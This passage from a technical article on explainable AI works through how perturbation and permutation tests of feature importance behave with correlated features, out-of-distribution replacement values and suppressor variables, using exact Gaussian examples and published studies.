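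Across the whole dataset, the average $D^2$ of real inputs is 2, the number of features. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the average to $2 / (1 - 0.81) = 10.5$, because the product $x_1 x_2$ then averages zero. About 35 percent of the surrogate inputs have a larger $D^2$ than 99 percent of the real ones. At a correlation of 0.99, the average after shuffling would be 100.5.

The mutual information is $-\frac{1}{2} \ln(1 - \rho^2) = 0.83$ nats, so a real input is typically $e^{0.83} \approx 2.3$ times as probable under the training distribution as under shuffling. This is an average over real inputs, but the test evaluates the model on surrogate inputs. Averaging over the surrogate inputs gives a divergence of 3.43 nats in the other direction, so they are typically 31 times less probable under the training distribution than under shuffling. If some of them are impossible, like the pregnant men, this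 second divergence is infinite.

### Broken dependence, implausible values and visible edges

In the Gaussian example, every value is ordinary, but the combination is strange because the replacement breaks the dependence between features. Other replacement rules can also introduce values that are strange on their own. A blood pressure of zero, for example, is strange rather than neutral, even if blood pressure is unrelated to every other column.

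Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, point out that a grey pixel in a photograph means the colour grey, not "no information". They also give an example with random noise. The network VGG19 classified a photograph of a bird as a ptarmigan with a probability of 0.44. Replacing the bird at the centre of the picture with noise lowered this to 0.19, but replacing part of the background lowered it further, to 0.16, which taken at face value would mean that the background mattered more than the bird.

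A background can be real evidence, since some birds live in snow, so removing it could have caused the drop. Yi and colleagues argue that the noise itself was the cause, because replacing the background with realistic pixels from a generative model made no notable difference. The comparison uses only one picture, but it separates the two explanations.

Changing a feature can also create visible edges, mainly in images. A grey square in a meadow adds four straight lines that were not in the photograph, and a network that relies on contours may respond to them, which may lower the score. If an attribution picks out exactly the pixels of a bird, deleting them leaves a bird-shaped hole that the network may still recognise, so the score may stay high. This is called mask leakage, and according to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), earlier work on a test called ROAD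 showed that it does occur.

A formula from *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2025) separates implausible values from broken dependence. If a replacement rule draws every feature independently, each from its own distribution $Q_i$, then

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, Q_1 Q_2 \cdots Q_d) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, Q_i) + C(p).$$

The sum measures how much the replacement values for each feature differ from that feature's usual values $p_i$. The last term, the total correlation $C(p)$, measures how strongly the features depend on one another. Marginal replacement reduces the sum to zero but leaves $C(p)$ unchanged, so choosing better values for each feature separately can't restore the dependence between features. An edge is a relation between neighbouring pixels, and thus a visible form of broken dependence, so the formula has no separate term for edges.

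### How the faults accumulate

Most tests on images remove many features. With marginal replacement, shuffling one more feature increases the divergence by the mutual information between that feature and those not yet shuffled. This follows from the definition of mutual information, which is never negative, so the divergence can't fall as more features are shuffled. The table shows four Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair and each column shuffled separately.

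| Features shuffled | Divergence in nats | Average $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 17.1 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 25.9 |
| 3 | 2.80 | 30.3 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 30.3 |

The first shuffle increases the divergence most, because it breaks a feature's links to three others. The last adds nothing, because no intact features remain. This weakens the argument that the early steps of a deletion test are safe because they change so little. A single wrong pixel in a smooth sky is already very improbable, although a network may not react to it. Shuffling features in groups helps slightly. Shuffling two of the four columns together gives a divergence of 1.14 nats, compared with 1.97 when they are shuffled separately.

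With constant replacement values, the distance can instead rise and then fall. In the two-feature example, setting the features to their averages one at a time moves the input from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$ and then to $(0, 0)$, with squared distances of 1.05, 5.26 and 0. The input is most unusual after the first change and reaches the centre of the data after the second.

With many features, even an input at the centre of the distribution is unusual. For a Gaussian distribution with 50,176 features, one for each pixel of a standard image, real inputs have squared distances from the centre close to 50,176. An input at the centre, with a distance of 0, would be unlike any of them, just as an image with the average colour at every pixel is unlike any photograph.

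*Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports a trade-off in which replacement rules that remove information efficiently also push images out of the training distribution faster. Part of this link may come from how the paper measures removal, which is by how low the network's average class scores fall. An unfamiliar image can lower those scores without losing much information. Insertion tests have the reverse problem because they start from an image already out of distribution. The paper argues that they therefore favour attributions that bring the network back to familiar inputs in the fewest steps.

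### When the replacement does no harm

If a feature is independent of the others, shuffling it produces inputs that stay in the training distribution. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, recall that in this case permutation importance with squared error equals twice the explained variance that a model would lose without the feature. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023) gives the same relation without the factor of two, which doesn't change how features rank.

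Correlated features are also harmless if the model behaves the same way everywhere. A linear model, for example, applies the same coefficients to a pregnant man as to anyone else. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, permutation importance depends only on the feature's coefficient and spread, regardless of correlations. They argue that the test gives misleading results when a flexible model, such as a random forest or a neural network, is trained on correlated features, and they support this with simulations in which they know the right answer.

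A model can also learn during training what a replacement value means. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) describes models that learn to treat zeros as missing values because they are trained on inputs with some features set to zero. An input with zeros is then part of the training distribution, but only if its pattern of missing features is like those in training. A model trained on images with scattered pixels missing may still perform poorly on an image with a large blank square.

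### Why the training data do not determine the result

Training does not directly constrain a model's output on inputs that never occur in the training data, so two models can give the same outputs on all real data but different outputs on the altered inputs.

A simple case has two features that are always equal, $x_1 = x_2$, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Consider the functions

$$x_1, \qquad x_2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad 10x_1 - 9x_2.$$

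These functions give identical outputs on every real input, so no amount of data from this distribution can distinguish them. Shuffling $x_1$ changes the output by the coefficient of $x_1$ times the change in $x_1$. The change in $x_1$ has a mean square of 2, so the mean squared change in the output is 2 for the first function, 0 for the second, 0.5 for the mean and 200 for $10x_1 - 9x_2$.

These functions fit the data equally well, so the training method determines which one the model learns. Ridge regression, for example, penalises large coefficients and would produce the mean. A perturbation test on the fitted model then partly measures the training method's inductive bias.

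Exact equality is an extreme assumption. At a correlation of 0.9, the mean squared difference between the outputs of $x_1$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ is 16.2, so the two would be easy to tell apart with ordinary data. At a correlation of 0.9999, it is only 0.016, and in a small dataset a modest amount of noise in the target can hide it.

Frye and colleagues generalise the argument to any constraint that real data satisfy, such as $x_1 - x_2 = 0$. Adding any multiple of the left-hand side to a model leaves its output on real data unchanged. The same trick can hide the use of a sensitive feature. If the other columns determine a person's sex, a model can compute sex from them instead of using the sex column, and a test that alters only that column will find no effect.

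In a similar experiment on census data, a neural network was trained to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000, then trained further with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5 percent of the data, but the marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero. The conditional Shapley values were similar for both networks. Because the predictions differed for 1.5 percent of the data, a small part of the fall in the marginal value could reflect a real change in the network's behavior.

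*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) removes this doubt by constructing models that all have zero test error and differ only away from the data. Marginal Shapley values still changed with these differences. If two features are always equal, the model $10x_1 - 9x_2$ has marginal Shapley values of 10 and −9 at the input $(1, 1)$, but conditional values of 0.5 and 0.5. Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem by Dominik Janzing and colleagues that the two kinds of value can differ by an arbitrary factor when features are perfectly correlated.

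The figure of 200 is still correct. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are readings from two thermometers in the same room. The function $10x_1 - 9x_2$ would multiply any error in the first thermometer by ten, and an engineer would want to know that before one of them breaks. The test shows what the mathematical function depends on, but the four functions are interchangeable on the data the model receives, so the test can't show what the model relies on for those data.

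Frye and colleagues doubt that marginal replacement is a good guide even to the function a neural network computes. Splicing real inputs together evaluates the network in regions where training has not constrained its behaviour, so they don't regard the method as a controlled study of how the output depends on a feature.

### Separating the loss of information from the effect of the replacement

Altering a feature does two things at once: it takes away the feature's real value and supplies a false one. The split below, a derivation made here, separates the two effects. Let $\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_{-j}]$ be the model's average output over all real inputs that share the remaining features $x_{-j}$. Adding and subtracting this term gives

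$$f(\tilde{x}) - f(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_{-j}] - f(x)}_{\text{information loss}} + \underbrace{f(\tilde{x}) - \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_{-j}]}_{\text{replacement effect}}.$$

The left-hand side is the change in output, $-\Delta_j$. The information loss involves only real inputs, so it is the same for all models that agree on real data. The replacement effect contains the model's output on the surrogate input, along with any error from extrapolation.

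The average $\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_{-j}]$ is a natural reference point. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) shows that, of all the ways to predict without a feature, this kind of average stays closest to the full model.

The function $10x_1 - 9x_2$ outputs 1 at the input $(1, 1)$. This time the features have a correlation of 0.9, so the average of $x_1$ among real inputs with $x_2 = 1$ is 0.9. The average output for those inputs is $9 - 9 = 0$, and the information loss is $0 - 1 = -1$. Setting $x_1$ to 0 gives the surrogate input $(0, 1)$, which has an output of $-9$, so the replacement effect is $-9 - 0 = -9$. The total change is $-10$.

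| Function | Original output | Information loss | Replacement effect | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mean of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | −0.05 | −0.45 | −0.5 |
| $10x_1 - 9x_2$ | 1 | −1 | −9 | −10 |

Wherever the output changes, nine tenths of the change comes from the replacement. Someone who knew only that $x_2 = 1$ would guess 0.9 for $x_1$, close to its real value of 1, but the test inserts 0. The proportion depends on the input. At $(2, 1)$, the guess is still 0.9 but the real value is 2, so for the function $x_1$ the information loss is −1.1 and the replacement effect is still −0.9.

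The replacement effect is not always an error. A single realistic draw also produces a nonzero effect, but the effect averages to zero over many draws. The effect of marginal replacement also averages to zero if the feature is independent of the others. If the features are correlated, the average replacement effect for a given input is usually not zero.

The split also works for mean squared changes if the new value does not depend on the old one except through the remaining features. The two parts then add up. The table shows this for shuffling $x_1$ in a linear function where its coefficient is 1.

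| Correlation | Information loss | Replacement effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.81 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

For independent features (top row), permutation importance is twice the lost variance because half of the total comes from losing the real value and half from the random value that replaces it. Hooker and Mentch proved that the total stays the same as the correlation rises. However, information loss makes up a shrinking share of it. In the bottom row, and in the earlier example with changes of 2, 0, 0.5 and 200, the entire total is replacement effect.

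In the nearest published precedent, Bénard and colleagues showed that with enough data, the permutation importance of a random forest approaches a sum of three terms. Two relate to standard measures of how much a feature contributes to the variance of the output, and the third grows with the dependence between features. Their proof assumes that every combination of values can occur and that the forest eventually learns the true function, so the third term is not an extrapolation error and more data would not remove it.

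Borgonovo and colleagues compare the two kinds of replacement for a model that predicts perfectly. With marginal replacement, a feature's importance is zero only if the function does not depend on that feature. With conditional replacement, the importance is twice the average variance in the output that remains once the other features are known, which equals twice the mean squared information loss. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, conditional replacement gives an importance of 0.38, compared with 2 for marginal replacement.

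Neither number is right for every purpose. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that conditional replacement preserves the joint distribution but changes the question. It also gives each of two identical columns an information loss of zero, even if the model relies only on those two columns. Outside textbook distributions, $\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_{-j}]$ is usually unknown, so an ordinary perturbation test doesn't show how much of the change is information loss and how much is replacement effect.

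## What exact calculations show about tests on correlated features

One can calculate the exact result of a perturbation test on a small artificial problem with a known distribution. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived both the best classifier and the test scores by hand for a problem with two features and two classes. One of the features has no relation to the class, but the tests still assign it importance.

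### A feature that contains only noise

The class $y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the features are

$$x_1 = y + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2.$$

The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are Gaussian with mean 0, variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$, and correlation $c$. Feature 1 is the class plus noise, while feature 2 is only noise and on its own predicts the class no better than chance. But because the two noise terms are correlated, a classifier can use $x_2$ to estimate part of the noise in $x_1$ and subtract it.

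Noise-cancelling headphones work in a similar way. The outer microphone picks up street noise and none of the music, but the music sounds worse if you tape over the microphone.

Feature 2 is a suppressor variable. The idea goes back at least to a 1941 report by Paul Horst and colleagues on predicting personal adjustment. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can diagnose the disease better if it corrects for age. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, and warn that a clinician who sees "sex" ranked high may conclude that the disease is more common in one sex. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) points out that lighting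 can be a suppressor in photographs, because a network may use the background to adjust for it.

### Why the best classifier uses it

The best possible classifier picks the class under which the input is more probable. Here both classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, centred on $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so the classifier picks the centre with the smaller Mahalanobis distance. When one squared distance is subtracted from the other, the quadratic terms cancel and a linear function remains, with weights proportional to

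$$\Sigma^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{2}{s_1^2 s_2^2 (1 - c^2)} \begin{pmatrix} s_2^2 \\ -c s_1 s_2 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -c s_1 / s_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Wilming and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1:

$$f(x) = \alpha \left( x_1 - \frac{c s_1}{s_2} x_2 \right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c s_1 / s_2)^2}}.$$

The classifier predicts class 1 if $f(x)$ is positive. It subtracts $(c s_1 / s_2) x_2$, which is the best estimate of the noise $\eta_1$ given $x_2$. The weight of $x_2$ is zero only if the noise terms are uncorrelated.

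The paper's illustrations use variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and include a correlation of 0.8. These values give weights of 0.70 and −0.71. Subtracting the estimated noise reduces the noise variance from $s_1^2 = 0.8$ to $s_1^2(1 - c^2) = 0.288$, which raises accuracy from 86.8 percent with $x_1$ alone to 96.9 percent with both features.

The benefit of also knowing $x_2$ is clearest for a single input. Someone who knows only that $x_1 = 0.5$ should give class 1 a probability of 78 percent. If $x_2$ is 0, the probability rises to 97 percent. If $x_2$ is 1, it falls to 3 percent, because $x_1$ was probably −1 before the noise raised it.

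The weights alone make the two features look equally important, and in other cases they can be much more misleading. With a correlation of −0.8 and variances of 1 and 0.15, $x_2$ has more than twice the weight of $x_1$.

### The scores for pixel flipping and permutation

Wilming and colleagues measure the classifier's error as the average of $(y - f(x))^2$. For pixel flipping, they set a feature's weight to zero, which has the same effect as replacing the feature with its average, 0. For permutation importance, they shuffle the feature's column. Both methods score a feature by how much the error rises.

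On real inputs, $f(x) = \alpha(y + \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise with variance $s_1^2(1 - c^2)$. The error is therefore

$$(1 - \alpha)^2 + \alpha^2 s_1^2 (1 - c^2) = 0.23.$$

Replacing $x_2$ with 0 brings back the noise that the classifier had removed, which has a variance of $c^2 s_1^2$. After multiplication by the squared weight $\alpha^2$, the error rises by

$$\text{flip}_2 = \alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2 = 0.25.$$

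Shuffling $x_2$ doubles the damage, because another row's noise adds the same variance again:

$$\text{PI}_2 = 2 \alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2 = 0.51.$$

The corresponding scores for $x_1$ are

$$\text{flip}_1 = 2\alpha - \alpha^2 + \alpha^2 s_1^2 (2c^2 - 1) = 1.02, \qquad \text{PI}_1 = 2\alpha + 2\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2 = 1.91.$$

The table adds the accuracy in each case, which follows from the same Gaussian distributions.

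| Input to the classifier | Error | Rise in error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| real features | 0.23 | | 96.9 percent |
| $x_1$ replaced with 0 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 50 percent |
| $x_2$ replaced with 0 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 86.8 percent |
| $x_1$ shuffled | 2.14 | 1.91 | 50 percent |
| $x_2$ shuffled | 0.74 | 0.51 | 80.9 percent |

The size of the error scores depends on how the weights are scaled, since doubling both weights would change every error without changing any decision. The accuracies don't depend on this scaling, and they lead to the same conclusion. $x_2$ matters in both tests, so an attribution that gives it a sizeable score passes as faithful. An attribution that gives it zero, on the grounds that $x_2$ is unrelated to the class, looks worse in any test that compares the sizes of the scores and effects.

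The tests do rank the two features correctly in this example. The permutation score of $x_1$ exceeds that of $x_2$ by exactly $2\alpha$, so $x_1$ always ranks first, even when the weight of $x_2$ is more than twice as large. Wilming and colleagues warn that keeping only the top-ranked features is not a general remedy, and their example ranks features by weight.

### Cumulative tests can disagree about a suppressor

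Tests that remove several features in a row are less consistent. We can show this by adding a third feature, $x_3$, that is unrelated to everything else and has a weight of zero. Two attributions both rank $x_1$ first, but one ranks the suppressor $x_2$ above the useless $x_3$, and the other ranks $x_3$ above $x_2$. The table lists the error for this case after zero, one, two and three features have been replaced with 0.

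| Direction of the test | $x_2$ ranked above $x_3$ | $x_3$ ranked above $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| most important first | 0.23, 1.25, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.23, 1.25, 1.25, 1.00 |
| least important first | 0.23, 0.23, 0.48, 1.00 | 0.23, 0.48, 0.48, 1.00 |

When features are removed from the bottom of the ranking, the attribution that credits the suppressor scores better, because the error stays low for longer. The attribution that prefers the useless feature scores better when features are removed from the top, because the error stays high for longer. Once $x_1$ is gone, the classifier has no signal left to clean up, so $x_2$ only adds noise to the output and removing it lowers the error.

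If the test records accuracy instead of squared error, the top-down version can't distinguish the two attributions, because accuracy is 50 percent once $x_1$ is removed. The bottom-up version still gives a better score to the one that credits the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues are right that removing a suppressor from the intact model makes its predictions worse, but whether crediting the suppressor improves an attribution's score in a cumulative test depends on which end of the ranking the test starts from.

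### A realistic replacement still raises the error

Unrealistic inputs don't seem to fully explain these results, though Wilming and colleagues come close to blaming them in their paper on suppressors. They attribute the failure of many methods to the fact that correlated features "cannot be manipulated independently", and they extend the criticism to tests that alter single features, since the altered inputs don't follow the distribution of the training data. If unrealistic inputs were the whole explanation, a test with realistic replacement values should show that $x_2$ is unimportant.

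It doesn't. Suppose that the test uses conditional replacement and draws a new value $x_2'$ given $x_1$. The pair $(x_1, x_2')$ then has exactly the same distribution as a real pair, so the average of $f^2$ stays the same. The error can change only because the output no longer lines up with the class as well as before:

$$\text{rise} = 2 \left( \mathbb{E}[y f(x_1, x_2)] - \mathbb{E}[y f(x_1, x_2')] \right).$$

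Using the formula that Wilming and colleagues give for the average of $x_2$ at a given $x_1$, this works out as

$$\text{rise} = 2 \alpha c^2 \, \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(y \mid x_1)].$$

The last factor is the average uncertainty about the class that remains once $x_1$ is known. It would be 1 if $x_1$ gave no information about the class and 0 if $x_1$ determined it completely. Numerical integration gives 0.378, and the error rises by 0.34.

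| Replacement | Rise for $x_1$ | Rise for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the average | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| marginal (shuffling) | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| conditional | 1.41 | 0.34 |

The realistic replacement makes $x_2$ look more important than replacement with 0 does, because $x_2$ is unrelated to the class only while $x_1$ is unknown. Once $x_1$ is known, $x_2$ provides a good deal of information about the class, as the drop from 97 to 3 percent showed. A replacement value drawn using only $x_1$ can't reproduce that information.

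Two other facts suggest that unusual inputs are not to blame. The classifier is linear, so there is essentially no extrapolation error. The altered inputs are also not very unusual, since the correlation between the two columns is only 0.53. It is this low because the difference between the classes adds variance to $x_1$ that $x_2$ does not share.

Suppression and out-of-distribution inputs are therefore separate problems, and either can occur without the other. For example, the identical thermometers in the previous section are both related to the target, so neither is a suppressor, but altering one still takes the input out of the training distribution. A better replacement rule helps with out-of-distribution inputs but doesn't solve the problem of suppression.

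### One function with two meanings

Haufe and colleagues argue more generally against looking at the model alone, because the same weights can cancel noise in one dataset and add up separate pieces of evidence in another. Their even simpler example, in which $x_1 = y - x_2$, allows an exact comparison. The best model is $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, which recovers $y$ perfectly.

Let $y$ now be a number instead of a class, and let $y$ and $x_2$ be independent, each with variance 1. Then $x_1$ has variance 2. For comparison, take a second dataset in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same variances but are independent, and the target is $x_1 + x_2$. The same function is a perfect model for this dataset too.

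| | First dataset: $x_2$ is a suppressor | Second dataset: $x_2$ is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of $x_2$ with the target | 0 | 0.58 |
| Permutation importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Importance with conditional replacement | 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 |

Permutation importance doesn't distinguish the two datasets. Shuffling $x_2$ worsens the predictions equally in both, although $x_2$ accounts for a third of the target's variance in the second dataset and none in the first. Conditional replacement gives lower scores for the first dataset, but the scores keep the same order and proportions, so nobody could identify the suppressor from them alone.

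This ambiguity matters when people use attributions to look for shortcuts, such as a model using a watermark on an image to guess the class. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that a watermark could instead be a pure suppressor and still receive a high score, because it helps the model remove unwanted variation. If the watermark disappears, a model that relies on it as a shortcut will do worse, but a model that uses it as a suppressor might not, since the unwanted variation may disappear too. The paper concludes that attributions alone can't show which way the model uses the watermark.

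### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from such examples. They want a useful attribution method to have what they call the statistical association property: if the method marks a feature as important, then the feature on its own must be statistically associated with the target. In symbols,

$$\phi_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y,$$

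where $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The condition works in one direction only. It forbids credit for unrelated features, but it does not require credit for every related one, because a model may have no use for some of them. The group describes the property as necessary but not sufficient.

They argue that people take "important" to imply such a relation, although the method does not guarantee one. A doctor who sees an unfamiliar feature on the list may reject a good model or come to believe that the feature is a sign of the disease. A scientist may run an experiment on it.

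Most popular methods lack the property. In the two-feature problem, Wilming and colleagues found that gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, partial dependence plots and SHAP all give $x_2$ a nonzero score. A counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision, also involves $x_2$. For the input $(1.5, 0.5)$, it lowers $x_1$ to about 1.0 and raises $x_2$ to about 1.0, even though changing the noise in a real object would not change its class.

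A few methods do give $x_2$ exactly zero. The simplest is called Pattern and scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. For $x_2$ this is

$$\text{Cov}(x_2, f) = \alpha \left( c s_1 s_2 - \frac{c s_1}{s_2} s_2^2 \right) = 0.$$

The classifier has removed the noise, so its output has no relation to $x_2$. Pattern needs both the weights and the data's covariances, and the other methods that passed also use the data's statistics.

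The conditional Shapley value takes the correlations into account but still gives the suppressor a nonzero value. At $(1.5, 0.5)$, the marginal value for $x_2$ is −0.36 and the conditional value is −0.06. The conditional value is the average of the change in expected output from revealing $x_2$ first, which is zero, and the change from revealing it after $x_1$, which is not. The association property rules out both marginal and conditional replacement here, although people often describe the dispute as a choice between the two.

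### The case for altering inputs independently

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) take the opposite view in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They start from the fact that a model is software, and they distinguish an object's true features from the numbers entered into the program. The two are normally equal, but an experimenter can enter a different weight for a patient without changing the height, even though weight and height are linked in real patients.

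The authors then apply the standard distinction in causal inference between observing a value and setting it. If we observe that a feature has the value $x_j$, we learn something about the features correlated with it. If we set the input to $x_j$, we learn nothing about them, and they keep their usual joint distribution. Writing $\text{do}$ for setting a value, the expected output is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{output} \mid \text{do}(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}})],$$

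where $T$ is the set of features that somebody sets and $\bar{T}$ contains the rest. The average on the right is the marginal one. To justify it, one needs to know only that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program. How age, blood pressure and disease cause one another in real patients doesn't come into it.

On this view, marginal replacement is the correct calculation. The inventors of the SHAP software had defined its scores with conditional averages, but used marginal averages as an approximation because they were easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the scores should have been defined with marginal averages, and that researchers working to estimate the conditional averages better were making SHAP worse.

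Their main example resembles BMI in the mortality model. The function is $f(x) = x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ that the function does not use. Conditional Shapley values split the credit equally between the two features, while marginal values assign it all to $x_1$.

Chen and colleagues think the right choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the application. They call the marginal version "true to the model" and the conditional version "true to the data", and add that most applications of explainable AI aim to explain the model. Even a bank or an employer can use conditional scores, which can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out. In their gene study, Chen and colleagues also avoided the choice by replacing the sparse linear model with one whose training spreads weight over correlated genes, so that ordinary marginal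 scores reflected the correlations better.

Changing a feature in the world can affect a model's output very differently from changing only that input. In the example with $x_1 = y - x_2$, the model outputs $x_1 + x_2$. Suppose that $y = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, so $x_1 = 0.5$ and the output is 1. If something in the world raises $x_2$ to 2, $x_1$ drops to −1 and the output is still 1. If an experimenter sets $x_2$ to 2 and leaves $x_1$ alone, the output rises to 2.5. Haufe and colleagues use this example to question whether it makes sense to say that such a model "uses" $x_2$. But the output stays at 1 in the first case only because the model adds $x_2$, which cancels the change in $x_1$.

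### How each position answers the three questions

The opening section separated three questions: which inputs the function depends on, what the model relies on for the data it receives, and which features are related to the target.

For the first, Janzing and colleagues are clearly right. The classifier gives $x_2$ a weight of −0.71, so a report that it doesn't depend on $x_2$ would be false. The association property is the wrong standard here. A developer who followed it and deleted every input with a Pattern score of zero would remove $x_2$ and raise the error rate from 3.1 to 13.2 percent. BMI in the mortality model is the reverse case. BMI could get some credit under the association property, since it is very likely related to mortality, but the function never uses it.

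It is harder to decide between the two sides when the question is what the model relies on for real data. The suppressor is important in this sense too, because conditional replacement stays within the training distribution and still raises the error by 0.34, so the association property fails again. But the argument for setting inputs independently does not settle this question either. It establishes that marginal replacement is a legitimate experiment on the function, but not that the resulting inputs resemble those the model will receive. As the previous section explained, unrealistic inputs are harmless for a linear classifier but can give misleading results when the model is flexible.

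Haufe and colleagues also apply their property to fairness, less convincingly. They point out that a hiring model with a nonzero weight on sex may only be removing sex-related variation from other features, to make its output independent of sex. That is a useful warning against jumping to conclusions, but it doesn't show that the attribution was wrong to flag the feature. A regulator who wants to know whether the model takes sex as an input, and whether changing that input would change the model's output, needs to be told that it does, even though the attribution can't explain why.

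The case for the association property is strongest when the question is about the target. Feature 2 is independent of the class by construction, yet all three replacement rules in the table above assign it importance. A researcher who used any of those scores to look for the causes of a disease would be investigating a feature unrelated to it. Even here, the property is only a first filter, because a feature can be associated with a disease without causing it. Symptoms are one example, and a watermark that happens to be more common in one class is another. Changing either would not cure the disease.

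The property also runs into trouble when features matter only in combination. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use an example with two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a shared disturbance $d$:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d, \qquad y = \text{sign}(s_1 s_2).$$

The best classifier uses $x_3$ to remove the disturbance from the other two features and then checks whether the signals have the same sign. The paper treats $x_3$ as the suppressor and the other two as the features that should receive credit. But $x_1$ on its own is also independent of $y$, because $s_2$ is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the value of $x_1$, and the same goes for $x_2$. Read literally, the property therefore forbids credit for all three. Relaxing it to allow credit for any feature that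 is informative together with others would allow credit for $x_1$ and $x_2$, but also for $x_3$.

The group acknowledges a version of this difficulty in the benchmark paper by Wilming and colleagues, which tests attributions on artificial images of 64 pixels. They note that objects of different classes may occupy the same places in an image, so that only the relations between pixels reveal the class. They leave the right definition for such cases to future work.

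As a practical compromise for simpler data, the same paper suggests testing each feature for an association with the target and keeping only those that a conventional attribution also marks as important. This list would leave out both the suppressor and the unused BMI. A scientist could use it to see which features associated with the target the model uses, but a developer would still need the suppressor on the list, because the model makes four times as many mistakes without it.

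## Experiments in which the right answer is known

The suppressor example used a linear classifier, which behaves the same way on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. To find out how perturbation tests work on flexible models, researchers run experiments in which they know in advance which features matter. They generate the data from a known formula, plant a feature in real data, or set the model's weights by hand. The main risk is that a trained model may not learn what its designer intended, in which case the expected answer is wrong for that model.

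### Ten features with known coefficients

Hooker and Mentch generated their data from the equation

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon.$$

Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. All features are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation the experimenter can choose. For this equation, a feature's permutation importance with squared error is twice its squared coefficient times its variance of 1/12.

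| Features | Coefficient | Permutation importance in the equation | Rank, from least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_6$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_7$ | 0.5 | 0.04 | 2 |
| $x_8$ | 0.8 | 0.11 | 3 |
| $x_1$ to $x_5$ | 1 | 0.17 | 4 to 8, tied |
| $x_9$ | 1.2 | 0.24 | 9 |
| $x_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.38 | 10 |

Hooker and Mentch simulated 50 datasets of 2,000 observations each. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network to each dataset, ranked the features by permutation importance, and averaged the ranks over the datasets. When all the features were independent, the average ranks for all three kinds of model matched the order of importance in the equation that generated the data, including the ties.

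When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, the linear regression still gave the right order. The forests and neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked them above $x_9$ too, which is a considerable error because $x_9$ is 44 percent more important than $x_1$ in the equation.

Strobl and colleagues in 2007 and Nicodemus and colleagues in 2010 had already found in simulations that random forests assign too much importance to correlated features. The comparison with linear regression helps explain why, since all three models were trained on the same correlated data but the test gave wrong results only for the two flexible ones.

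### How the leaves of a tree create importance

Hooker and Mentch looked for the cause in a simpler problem, where $y$ equals $x_1$ plus a little noise. The second feature, $x_2$, does not affect $y$ but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. They trained 100 forests, each on 200 observations.

A decision tree splits the data with a series of questions, such as whether $x_1$ is above 0.6, until each branch ends in a leaf that holds a few training observations. Its prediction for a new input is the average target of the observations in the leaf where that input falls. With two features, every leaf is a rectangle, and together the rectangles cover the whole square of possible inputs, including the parts with no data.

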